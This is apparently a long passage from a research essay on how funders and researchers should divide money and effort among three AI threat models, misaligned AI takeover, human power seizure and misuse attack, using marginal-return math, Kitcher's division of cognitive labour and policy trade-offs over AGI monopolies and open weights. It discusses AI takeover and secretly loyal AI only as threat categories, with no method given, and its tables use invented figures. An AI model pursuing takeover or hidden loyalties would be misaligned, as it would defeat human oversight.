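The commenters' most serious worry was that a drastic plan to slow down AI could do harm. Such a plan can look reasonable to someone who assumes there is no other way to survive, and it is easy to assume this without noticing. If the plan ruins a solution that other people would have found, that loss should count against it, but a researcher who considers only the futures in which her plan is needed will leave it out.

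## When to concentrate a budget and when to spread it

The earlier table of projects shows only the value of spending the next ten million dollars. A funder with a billion dollars can't assume that her hundredth grant to prevent power seizures would do as much good as her first, because she would make the most promising grants first. To divide a large budget, she needs to know how quickly the returns fall as spending grows.

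She can find the best split by asking whether it would help to move a single dollar. Suppose that spending x dollars against a threat brings a benefit f(x) if that threat model is true. To see the effect of credence alone, suppose also that f is the same for all three threat models and that the three catastrophes are equally bad. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are her credences, the expected benefit of her whole budget is

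p₁f(x₁) + p₂f(x₂) + p₃f(x₃).

The benefit of the next dollar, called the marginal return, is f′(x). If she moves a dollar from takeover to power seizure, she gains p₂f′(x₂) and loses p₁f′(x₁). As long as the gain is larger, she should keep moving dollars. She should stop when

p₁f′(x₁) = p₂f′(x₂) = p₃f′(x₃).

So the marginal return, weighted by credence, should be equal for every threat model that gets money. A threat model should get nothing if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere. (If the threats differ in severity or tractability, she multiplies those into the weights too.)

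Splitting a budget so that marginal returns are equal works only if those returns fall as spending rises. If they rise, that split is the worst one, because moving a dollar in either direction would help.

### How the curve changes the split

If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of spending brings the same benefit, so going from 10 to 20 million dollars does as much good as going from 1 to 2 million. The marginal return at spending level x is then proportional to 1/x. Weighted by credence p, it is proportional to p/x, which is equal across the threat models when spending is proportional to credence. This gives a split of 40, 35 and 25 per cent.

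If the benefit grows as the square root of spending, a funder has to spend four times as much to double it. The marginal return on spending x is then proportional to 1/√x, so to maximize expected benefit, the funder should spend on each theory in proportion to the square of its credence. For credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the squares are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which give budget shares of about 46, 36 and 18 per cent.

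More generally, if the benefit grows as x to the power a, with a between 0 and 1, spending should be proportional to p to the power 1/(1 − a). When a is 0.9, that means the tenth power of credence. A lead of five points then becomes enormous:

| Returns to spending | Takeover | Power seizure | Misuse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 per cent | 35 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Square root | 46 per cent | 36 per cent | 18 per cent |
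| Power of 0.9 | 79 per cent | 21 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Constant | 100 per cent | 0 | 0 |

(The third row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Under constant returns, each dollar does as much as the one before, so takeover remains the best use of every dollar and gets the whole budget.

Someone who doesn't know which curve is right can check how much each plan would lose if she picked the wrong one. The next table shows the share of the best possible benefit that three simple plans give up:

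| Plan | Square root | Power of 0.9 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on takeover | 32 per cent | 2 per cent | 0 |
| In proportion to credence | less than 1 per cent | 6 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Equal thirds | 2 per cent | 9 per cent | 17 per cent |

Spending in proportion to credence never loses more than 14 per cent on these curves, while putting everything on the leading theory can lose almost a third. So a 40/35/25 split is a reasonable choice for a funder who controls the whole budget and doesn't know how fast returns fall.

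Thresholds are the exception. Suppose each programme achieves nothing until it has 60 per cent of the budget, perhaps because it must first build and staff a secure laboratory. Splitting the budget into equal thirds, or into 40, 35 and 25 per cent, would then achieve nothing. The budget can bring only one programme to its threshold, and if severity and tractability are equal, the funder should choose takeover and save whatever that programme doesn't need. Here, as under constant returns, following the leading threat model happens to give the right answer.

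### Small donors and dominant funders

The percentages above describe how a whole field should divide its money. Returns fall as the best opportunities get funded, regardless of who funds them. A donor who divides her own gift 40, 35 and 25 is therefore mistakenly applying percentages meant for the field's total budget.

Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that the field already spends 100 million dollars, divided as follows (the figures are invented):

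| Threat model | Credence | Already spent | Credence points per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 40 per cent | 70 million | 0.57 |
| Power seizure | 35 per cent | 10 million | 3.50 |
| Misuse attack | 25 per cent | 20 million | 1.25 |

The last column shows the relative value of the next dollar. A dollar spent on preventing power seizures does about six times as much good as one spent on preventing takeovers, so someone with a million dollars to give should spend all of it on preventing power seizures. Splitting it 40, 35 and 25 percent would achieve about half as much.

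A larger funder would also start with power seizure. After she had given 18 million dollars, work on power seizure would no longer be a better use of money than work on misuse attack, and she should begin to fund both. After 75 million, the field's totals would be 70, 61.25 and 43.75 million, which is the best split of 40, 35 and 25 per cent of 175 million. She would have brought the field to that split without funding work on the threat she thinks most likely. Only a funder with more than 75 million should support all three.

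*The one charity theorem*, an informal proof for ordinary donors, gives the general argument for concentrating small gifts. If the good that charities do depends smoothly on their funding, a small enough gift changes it almost in proportion to the gift's size. The donor therefore does the most good by giving everything to the charity that would do the most with an extra dollar, unless two are exactly tied. This holds even if she is unsure which charity that is, because her estimate of what each dollar will do already includes that uncertainty. So the researcher's doubt about whether takeover deserves 40 per cent or 35 isn't in itself a reason to split a small gift.

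The economist Steven Landsburg had made the same case in Slate, in *Giving your all* (1997). He imagines a donor who plans to give to the anti-poverty charity CARE today and to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If she heard that a stranger had just given to CARE, she would still give to CARE. Her own gift today changes CARE's needs no more than the stranger's would, so it is hard to see why it should make her switch charities tomorrow.

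The argument fails when a gift is large compared with what it pays for. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* makes an exception for very large gifts and for gifts to very small charities. A million dollars is little to a large research institute, but it could double the budget of a group of five people, who might struggle to spend it well. A donor who has decided to focus on the risk of power seizure might therefore support several small groups that work on it.

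Thresholds can also make it right to split a gift, if two projects each need a small sum to go ahead and the donor knows how much each one lacks. *The one charity theorem* gives the example of Kickstarter, a website where a project gets its money only if pledges reach a target. A backer usually can't tell whether her pledge will be the one that meets the target. Each dollar therefore raises the chance of success only a little, and she again has reason to give only to the best use.

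She should count the money other people will spend as well as what they have already spent. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prioritize risks that might come early. More people will probably work on every risk later, when extra work will do less good, but their help will come too late for a catastrophe that arrives first. Donors also need to know one another's current plans. If 50 of them each saw the table above and separately gave a million dollars to work on preventing power seizure, the later gifts would have done more good elsewhere.

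### What is known about returns in AI safety

Cotton-Barratt argues for logarithmic returns to research spending. He assumes that a field's problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. There might then be about as many problems that cost around $1 million to solve as problems that cost around $100,000. Solving the expensive group would produce about the same total benefit for ten times the money. If people solve the easy problems first, each doubling of spending buys roughly the same amount of progress.

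People rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also models a field that works on everything at once. In one version there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. When total spending doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal return falls by a factor of about 1.4, as it does on the square-root curve, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. He doubts that real fields behave like this model, because they usually find new questions as they answer old ones.

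The historical evidence that Cotton-Barratt cites comes from other subjects. Nicholas Rescher found in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States followed a similar pattern, though possibly for other reasons. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field scaled with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones.

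AI safety is a new field, so the square root might be the better guess, which would give a split of 46, 36 and 18. But Wagner-Döbler counted people, and a field can have many excellent researchers without making anyone safer. The assumption that no discovery dwarfs the rest is also doubtful. If preventing a takeover depends on one breakthrough in alignment, spending could achieve little for years and then a great deal at once.

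Two economists have recently written down explicit curves for AI, and both curves are assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its systems, making them safer and serving customers. Half of the company's learning about safety requires no dedicated computing power and comes, for example, from studying systems it has already released. The other half grows as the square root of the share of computing power given to safety research. If that share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, learning rises by ½ × (√2 − 1), or about a fifth.

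Gan uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set how much learning lowers risk. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75 to 40 per cent. He says his results show what those judgments imply and don't estimate the real probability of a catastrophe. Only the square-root half matters for dividing a budget, since the other half arrives whatever the funder does. If the same curve held for each threat, the funder should again choose about 46, 36 and 18.

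*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a very different curve, in which each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. In the paper's baseline, money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total.

His paper doesn't address dividing money between threats, but the curve can be applied to each one separately. The funder should then spend only on takeover until its marginal return has fallen by an eighth, from 40 to 35. With his baseline numbers, that happens only after she has spent about 19 per cent of a year's GDP. Returns would be practically constant over any budget a foundation could have, so all the money would go to takeover.

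Jones chose the curve for spending on the scale of a whole economy, where the first million dollars and the thousandth million have about the same effect. Their effects probably differ in a field such as power concentration, where only a few dozen people work, so it would be a mistake to treat this result as advice for foundations.

Jones also shows how much depends on how effective spending is, which he assumes and doesn't measure. In most of his scenarios, raising spending by 1 per cent from its best level lowers the risk by about 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, but the figure ranges from about 0.06 to 0.7. He then ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

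### When more than one catastrophe can happen

So far we have assumed that exactly one threat model is true. Suppose instead that the threats are independent and humanity has to survive all of them. The chance of doing so is then the product of the chances of surviving each one.

The value of reducing one risk depends on the size of the others, as in Taylor and MacAskill's estimates. Suppose a project cuts the risk of a takeover from 20 to 10 per cent. If the only other risk is 10 per cent, the chance of survival rises from 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, a gain of 9 points. If the other risk is 50 per cent, survival rises only from 40 to 45 per cent, because in half the cases where the project prevents a takeover, the other catastrophe happens anyway.

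In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord combines separate dangers into a total existential risk. As EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains, people can then compare dangers by how much each contributes to the total, on the assumption that they differ in probability but not in severity. One way to measure a contribution is to ask how far the total would fall if the danger disappeared. The answer depends on how the dangers are related, as two risks of 10 and 20 per cent show:

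| Relation between the risks | Total risk | Fall if the 10 per cent risk disappears | Fall if the 20 per cent risk disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 30 per cent | 10 points | 20 points |
| They are independent | 28 per cent | 8 points | 18 points |
| The smaller happens only with the larger | 20 per cent | 0 | 10 points |

The last row matters for AI because fast progress could make several catastrophes likely at once, in which case a funder who removed only the smaller risk would save nobody.

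Spreading money across independent risks can also be justified when each dollar spent on a given risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best split for this case. For each risk, they divide the current chance of survival by the amount a dollar adds to it. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Each dollar raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the money should be divided between the two risks.

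Suppose that the chances of surviving two risks are 40 and 50 per cent, and that the whole budget would add 40 percentage points to either. If everything goes to the first, overall survival is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. If five-eighths goes to the first and the rest to the second, both chances become 65 per cent and overall survival is 42.25 per cent. But if the budget could add only 4 points, all of it should go to the first, because it would run out before the two chances were equal, so small donors should concentrate here too.

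People find this kind of problem hard. In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 American participants divided an imaginary 100 million dollars among three risks. They correctly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the problem to stress the chance of survival didn't fix this. The participants weren't professional funders, but anyone to whom an even split seems sensible has some reason to check the arithmetic.

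When the total risk is moderate, multiplying by the chance of surviving the other risks makes little difference. Ord put the total risk this century at 1 in 6, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all the risks other than any given one is between 5 in 6 and 1. Cutting one risk by a percentage point is therefore worth at most 1.2 times as much as cutting another by a point. Estimates of tractability will usually be off by far more than that. But if someone puts the total at 80 per cent, a point off one risk could be worth up to five times as much as a point off another, so she should do the full multiplication.

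### The comparison with financial portfolios

People who want AI safety money spread across many approaches sometimes compare a funder to an investor. Both may have good reasons to diversify, but their reasons differ.

An ordinary investor faces nearly constant returns, because her thousandth share in a company earns as much as her first. If she cared only about expected profit, she would put everything into the share with the highest expected return. She diversifies because she is risk averse. Losing half her savings would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help, and holding shares that don't rise and fall together makes a large loss less likely.

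Risk aversion gives a funder no reason to spread her budget when there are only two outcomes, a catastrophe or none. Whatever value she puts on each, she will prefer the option more likely to avoid catastrophe, because no outcome lies in between. Suppose her whole budget would remove 10 per cent of whichever risk she spent it on. Under constant returns, spending it all on takeover would prevent 4 of every 100 catastrophes, and splitting it equally between takeover and power seizure would prevent 3.75. Under square-root returns, the equal split would prevent about 5.3, making it the better choice even though her attitude to risk is the same.

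One catastrophe may kill far more people than another, and a funder who is especially averse to the worst outcomes should move money towards preventing them. That needn't mean spreading the money more evenly.

She might instead dislike the thought that all her own money went to the wrong threat. With the equal split, the chance that some of it went to the right one rises from 40 to 75 per cent. But under constant returns the split prevents fewer catastrophes, so she would be putting her own peace of mind ahead of other people's safety. Landsburg suspects that most people who divide their gifts among many charities do something similar.

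He also points out that buying one technology share brings an investor noticeably closer to owning enough of them, so the next purchase should be something else. An ordinary gift makes no noticeable difference to world hunger, so it gives the donor no such reason to switch causes. For AI risks, whether there is a reason to switch depends on the size of the gift. Ten million dollars could noticeably change the amount of work on power concentration, and it would then be reasonable to consider other risks for the next ten million.

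A donor can rely on other people's grants to cover the theories she doesn't fund, whereas an investor needs a balanced portfolio of her own because other people's shares won't pay for her retirement. If everyone else is funding work on takeovers, a donor can make the field more balanced by giving her whole budget to work on power seizure.

Finally, an investor's gains can make up for her losses. A venture capital fund can do well with nine failed companies and one enormous success, but avoiding nine catastrophes doesn't make up for suffering a tenth. If the risks are independent, success against one is a reason to spend more on the others.

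## Why a research community should not all work on the leading theory

Researchers divide themselves among threat models much as funders divide money, except that usually nobody is in charge and each researcher picks her own work. If they all have the same evidence and each works on the theory she finds most credible, they will all work on the same theory.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) argues that it can be bad for a research community if everyone works on the leading theory, even if each member is being reasonable. Kitcher's example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in the 1770s, but by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that in 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier moved the evidential support for phlogiston from 51 per cent to 49. If all chemists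 followed the evidence, the whole profession would have changed sides as soon as the news got round. Someone who wanted the profession to find the truth would have preferred some chemists to switch later.

He also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Their choice may have been unreasonable on the evidence of the time, but it benefited geology.

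### Six researchers and three threat models

Suppose that six researchers all hold the credences of the running example and that work on a false threat model achieves nothing. If n of them work on the true threat model, their chance of finding a way to prevent the catastrophe is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. That is 50 per cent for one researcher, 75 per cent for two and 87.5 per cent for three.

If all six work on takeover, their chance of preventing the catastrophe is 0.40 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or about 39 per cent. If two work on each threat model, the chance is 75 per cent whichever model is true.

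| Takeover | Power seizure | Misuse attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 39 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 56 per cent |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 66 per cent |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 74 per cent |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 75 per cent |

Much of the gain comes from the first person to leave. The sixth researcher on takeover adds only 0.6 percentage points, because the other five would almost certainly have solved the problem without her. On power seizure she would add 17.5 points. Even if she thinks takeover is the more likely catastrophe, she would do 28 times as much good by switching to power seizure.

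Majority credence in takeover would change this only slightly. If credence in takeover were 60 per cent and the other two theories kept their present ratio, the best division would be three, two and one. All six should work on takeover only if credence in it is above about 95 per cent.

Kitcher uses the same kind of curve for a choice between two methods. If n people work on method i, it succeeds with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)), where pᵢ is how promising the method is and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. (In the example with six researchers, k is about 0.69.) With N people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

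n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

The other method gets N − n people, so the favourite's lead is (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k. This lead does not depend on N, so on this curve the favourite should get the same number of extra people however large the community is. In the example, the ideal split gives takeover a fifth of a researcher more than power seizure.

The conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. Kitcher also considers a curve on which progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of people. In that case, if the community is too small to staff even one method fully, everyone should work on the better method.

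He treats the choice between theories separately, because there the community also has to find out which theory is true. Suppose that one of two theories is true, with credences q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses u₁. Backing the favourite is then worth (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the community gives both theories a proper chance, the true one overcomes its problems with probability p and settles the dispute, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing the work is better when

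p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If takeover and power seizure were the only candidates, with credences in the ratio 40 to 35, their credences would differ by one fifteenth. Dividing the community between them would then be better than having everyone work on takeover, unless p was tiny or a late answer was worth very little.

### What might produce the division

Nobody assigns scientists to theories, but Kitcher suggests that vanity can spread them out. In his model, selfish scientists want a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each scientist's chance therefore falls as more people use the same method, which gives some of them a reason to choose a less popular one.

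If all six researchers work on takeover, each has about a 6.6 per cent chance of the prize, and the first to move to power seizure raises hers to 17.5 per cent. People keep moving until three work on takeover, two on power seizure and one on misuse attack, when nobody can gain by switching. The group then has a 74 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is almost the best possible, although none of them was trying to help the group.

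Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), applies this idea to the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens thinks it makes sense to reward only the first discovery because a second brings society little extra benefit. According to Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), Strevens argues that the rule draws more people to promising programmes than a scheme that rewarded every programme for its expected contribution, while still leaving some people on the others.

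These models assume that every scientist knows what everyone else is working on and how much each project would gain from another person, as Weisberg (2010) points out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he describes work with Ryan Muldoon in which they found that Kitcher's and Strevens's results change when two key assumptions are weakened slightly. Romero objects that under the priority rule, the first person to publish a finding gets the credit whether or not it holds up. One large project replicated only about 39 per cent of published psychology findings. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen replicated 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer studies, and other researchers had cited the studies that failed to replicate about as often as those that succeeded. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*,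 also doubt that the priority rule works as Strevens says, because of how news of discoveries spreads.

I expect prizes to work even less well for AI catastrophes. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer.

Claims to have made an AI takeover less likely are hard to check, and nobody wins a prize for preventing a catastrophe. Safety researchers compete for credit, but they get it for papers, so they may crowd into the topics that are easiest to publish on.

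### Limited communication and stubbornness

In Kevin Zollman's models, scientists choose between two options, such as treating ulcers with antacids or with antibiotics. Each scientist tests the option she currently thinks is better, with no prize at stake, and updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to. If a run of bad luck produces misleading results that persuade everyone to drop the better option, nobody is left to collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

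Zollman simulated groups of ten scientists, running each set-up 10,000 times. Weisberg reports that groups arranged in a ring, with each scientist linked only to two neighbours, reached the truth more often than groups in which every scientist was linked to all the others. When the fully connected groups did reach the truth, they were about five times faster.

Ulcers are also his historical example. A 1954 study by Palmer convinced doctors that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and that belief lasted until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned it in the 1980s. If fewer people had read Palmer, someone might have kept looking for bacteria.

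Stubbornness has a similar effect, because a scientist who is slow to change her mind keeps testing an unpopular option. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) reviews several other traits that help in the same way, including mild confirmation bias and moderate distrust between groups. But too much of any of these traits stops the community from ever agreeing. The community benefits from "transient diversity", a period of disagreement that eventually ends.

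Later work weakened the case for limiting communication. Wu and O'Connor describe a 2017 paper by Rosenstock and colleagues, which points out that almost every group solves an easy problem, so limiting communication helps mainly with hard ones. Good data are scarcest for hard problems, and the groups become more accurate by going without useful data for a long time. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In one, teams of six whose members all saw one another's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. Another study found that poorly connected groups generally did worse.

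Zollman's scientists also get steady feedback, which people working on AI catastrophes mostly don't. Testing antibiotics on ulcers shows whether they work, but ten years of work on power seizures might not show whether one was ever likely. A disagreement about threat models could therefore last much longer than is useful.

### Explorers and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon model scientists as foragers on a grid of 10,201 possible approaches to a topic. Each approach has some scientific value, and the values rise to two peaks. A scientist can see only the eight squares around her own. "Followers" move towards neighbouring approaches that others have already tried with better results, while "mavericks" prefer approaches that nobody has tried.

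The mavericks did far better than the followers. A community of 400 mavericks explored 90 per cent of the valuable approaches in 200 rounds, while 400 followers explored 17 per cent in 1,000 rounds. Groups of 200 followers found both peaks only 12 per cent of the time. Adding a few mavericks to a community of followers also helped the followers, who could move into areas the mavericks had opened up. Weisberg expected mixed communities to do best once he made each maverick use ten times the resources of a follower, but all-maverick communities usually still did better unless resources were very tight.

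Part of this result comes from the scoring. The measure of progress is the share of valuable squares that anyone has visited, and mavericks follow a rule that sends them to unvisited squares. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued in 2015 that the original conclusions rested on errors, and that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. The model is also about finding good approaches to one topic, so it gives some reason to want unconventional people within each threat model, but little guidance on how many people should work on each.

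### Working on a theory without believing it

A researcher who switches to studying misuse attacks for the good of the field still gives the misuse theory only 25 per cent credence. She can work on it without pretending to believe it. Philosophers have described at least three attitudes that could guide her work.

For L. Jonathan Cohen, accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, whatever she privately thinks. Larry Laudan used "pursuit" for the decision to develop a theory further. He thought scientists could reasonably pursue a young theory that was making fast progress while accepting an older one that had solved more problems. In 2018, Will Fleisher proposed "endorsement", a stronger commitment. A researcher who endorses a theory works from it and defends it against critics, without having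 to believe it. Her reasons for endorsing it can include how her field divides its labour.

Kitcher doubts that separating belief from pursuit is enough to solve his puzzle. If a scientist cares only about having true beliefs herself, she should pursue the more likely theory as well as believe it, since developing a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. Pursuing the less likely theory starts to make sense when she considers what her colleagues are doing and wants the group to succeed. Likewise, the sixth researcher in the example leaves takeover because five people are already working on it.

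Endorsing a theory can mislead others in a way that pursuing it doesn't. If a researcher publicly defends the view that power seizure is the main danger, readers and the people who compile expert surveys may take this for her credence. She could avoid the problem by saying that she thinks power seizure is 35 per cent likely and that too few people work on it, but this may inspire her less than defending the view would. Wu and O'Connor warn that asking scientists to work on projects they don't prefer could make them less productive and less focused.

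### Diversity in AI safety

In AI safety, the usual reference for this argument is Viktoriya Krakovna's 2017 blog post *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She argued that since nobody knew how advanced AI would work, different teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of them would turn out to be right. For example, teams that expected future systems to closely resemble current ones ran experiments on current systems, while teams that didn't did more theoretical work. She thought the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was useful partly because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

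Her list of neglected assumptions is nine years old and concerns technical questions about making AI systems safe. A field could work on every assumption in it and still have nobody working on power seizures.

Krakovna's test is also too permissive. She considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions, but there are far more reasonable assumptions than researchers. If a fourth threat model took credence from the other three in proportion to their credences, Kitcher's approach would assign it one of the six researchers only if its own credence was above about 11 per cent.

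A field can also be diverse when all its researchers work on the theories they favour. If two of the six researchers favour each threat model, this produces the best division in the table. Real disagreement might create some of this diversity, since every scenario in the 2020 survey had at least one strong supporter. But work on each theory needs funding, and the number of people who favour a theory may not match the number who should work on it.

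Sharing evidence can also remove this kind of diversity. Suppose the six discuss their evidence until they all reach credences of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Their beliefs may well have improved, but if each still works on the theory she thinks most likely, all six will work on takeover, and their chance of success will fall from 75 to 39 per cent. Researchers who are good at learning from one another therefore have more need to coordinate their work.

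By 80,000 Hours' rough head counts, about 1,000 people work on alignment and control and a few dozen on power concentration, so the field seems lopsided. The counts don't show how the thousand divide among research agendas, but Kitcher's formula gives an idea of what would justify such a gap. With the credences of 40 and 35 per cent, and 50 people in the smaller group, a lead of 950 is right only if each researcher has about one chance in 7,000 of solving her problem. If each had one chance in 1,000, the lead should be about 130.

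One defence of the present division is that takeover is much likelier or much worse than power seizure. With one chance in 1,000 each, likelihood and severity together would have to make takeover about 2.6 times as important, which many researchers believe. Another defence is that alignment has more work ready for people to do. But the division probably also partly reflects history, since alignment had research groups and training programmes first.

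### The case for concentrating

Diversity can keep bad research programmes going. In the example, moving one of the six to a threat model with 2 per cent credence would gain 1 percentage point and lose about 6. Wu and O'Connor add that outsiders can exploit disagreement. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company that disliked limits on its power could similarly fund sincere researchers who think misuse by outsiders is the greater danger.

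The shortage of good researchers is a more general reason to concentrate on the leading theory. The example above gave each of the six researchers an even chance of solving their problem, which is remarkably high for a problem that might end civilisation. If each had a 1 per cent chance instead, putting all six on takeover would succeed 2.3 per cent of the time, against 2.0 per cent for putting two on each theory. With six people, concentrating is best whenever each person's chance is below about 2.6 per cent, because so few people would rarely solve the same problem twice. In a field of 1,000, however, at least one person should move from takeover to power seizure unless each person's chance is below about one in 7,500.

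Viola (2015) notes in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that moving scientists from one method to another is costly, which makes training and recruitment important. A field that wants more work on biosecurity may therefore do better to recruit biologists than to retrain neural network experts.

If advanced AI arrives soon, a new programme may not have time to reach a useful size. Short timelines particularly weaken Zollman's argument, because his groups accept a delay in return for a better chance of eventually agreeing on the truth. They weaken Kitcher's less, because two researchers on each threat model are a hedge from the day they start, even if nobody knows yet which theory is true. With decades to spare, the six could work together on takeover and then on power seizure, but with only a few years they would have to work on both at once or neglect one.

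## When threat models recommend opposite policies

A field can fund research on both AI takeovers and power seizures by people, but compromising on policy is harder. A government can't confine the most powerful AI systems to one guarded laboratory and also let anyone download them, and either choice would lower some risks and raise others. Two of the hardest disagreements of this kind are over how many organisations should build the most advanced AI and whether developers should publish their models' weights.

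### How many organisations should build advanced AI

Some proposals would give one well-guarded project a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, favours a monopoly run by a coalition of democracies. A developer without rivals could slow down at the most dangerous stage, when even a few months' pause might be "hugely valuable". It could also ban especially dangerous uses and more easily protect its model weights from theft. A monopoly might therefore lower the risk of both a takeover and a misuse attack.

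Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the opposing case, tentatively concluding that merging all Western AGI development would do more harm than good. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. It would probably also work more closely with the US government, because one president can't deal closely with every company. A small group could then seize power more easily, and fewer outsiders could discover whether someone had secretly trained the AI to obey him.

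According to the same note, a merger probably wouldn't make a takeover much less likely. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights. Competition also has some benefits, since companies that want to look responsible publish safety research and scrutinise one another. But with several projects, a thief has to breach only the one with the worst security.

It isn't clear that fewer advanced AI systems would be safer than many. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a simple model in which each superintelligent system has some chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals don't conflict with humanity's survival. If that chance is one half and there is only one system, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If there are many systems and they bargain, the aligned half could secure about half of the world's resources, and humanity would survive.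 But the systems might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might be more capable, so the philosophers don't say which situation is safer.

Both Forethought notes present their conclusions as very uncertain. The one in favour of an international project says in a footnote that its author has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about concentrated power, acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

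### Whether to publish model weights

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study and alter the model as well as run it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend such releases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Open models make it harder for a few companies to dominate the market. They also let outside researchers study risks and give defenders the same tools as attackers. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, a single flaw could expose all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows.

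The same openness creates risks. A terrorist could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer could not monitor his use of it or take it back. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that promoting open-source AI might release a superintelligence nobody can control, if one is possible. The draft treaty in Forethought's note on an international project treats publishing weights as a major decision requiring a two-thirds vote. It also defines a secure model as one that nobody could realistically alter into an unsafe one. No open model would meet that definition as long as people can strip out its safeguards.

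### Restriction, diffusion and a mixed policy

Suppose the researcher in the running example now advises a government. It could restrict frontier AI to one secured project, or diffuse it by encouraging many developers and open weights. A mixed policy would license several developers, let outsiders inspect them, and allow the release of weaker models only. The table gives invented losses under each threat model, with higher numbers being worse:

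| Policy | Takeover (40 per cent) | Power seizure (35 per cent) | Misuse attack (25 per cent) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.80 | 8 |
| Diffuse | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6.15 | 7 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2 |

The expected loss from restriction is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.8. A policy's regret under a given threat model is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that threat model. If the danger is a power seizure, restriction has a loss of 10 and diffusion has a loss of 2, so restriction has a regret of 8.

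Threat models with 65 per cent of her credence favour restriction, so she would choose it under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. But the mixed policy has the lowest expected loss and the lowest maximum regret, although it isn't the best policy under any threat model. If no mixed policy is possible, restriction has the lower expected loss (4.8 against 6.15), but diffusion has the lower maximum regret (7 against 8).

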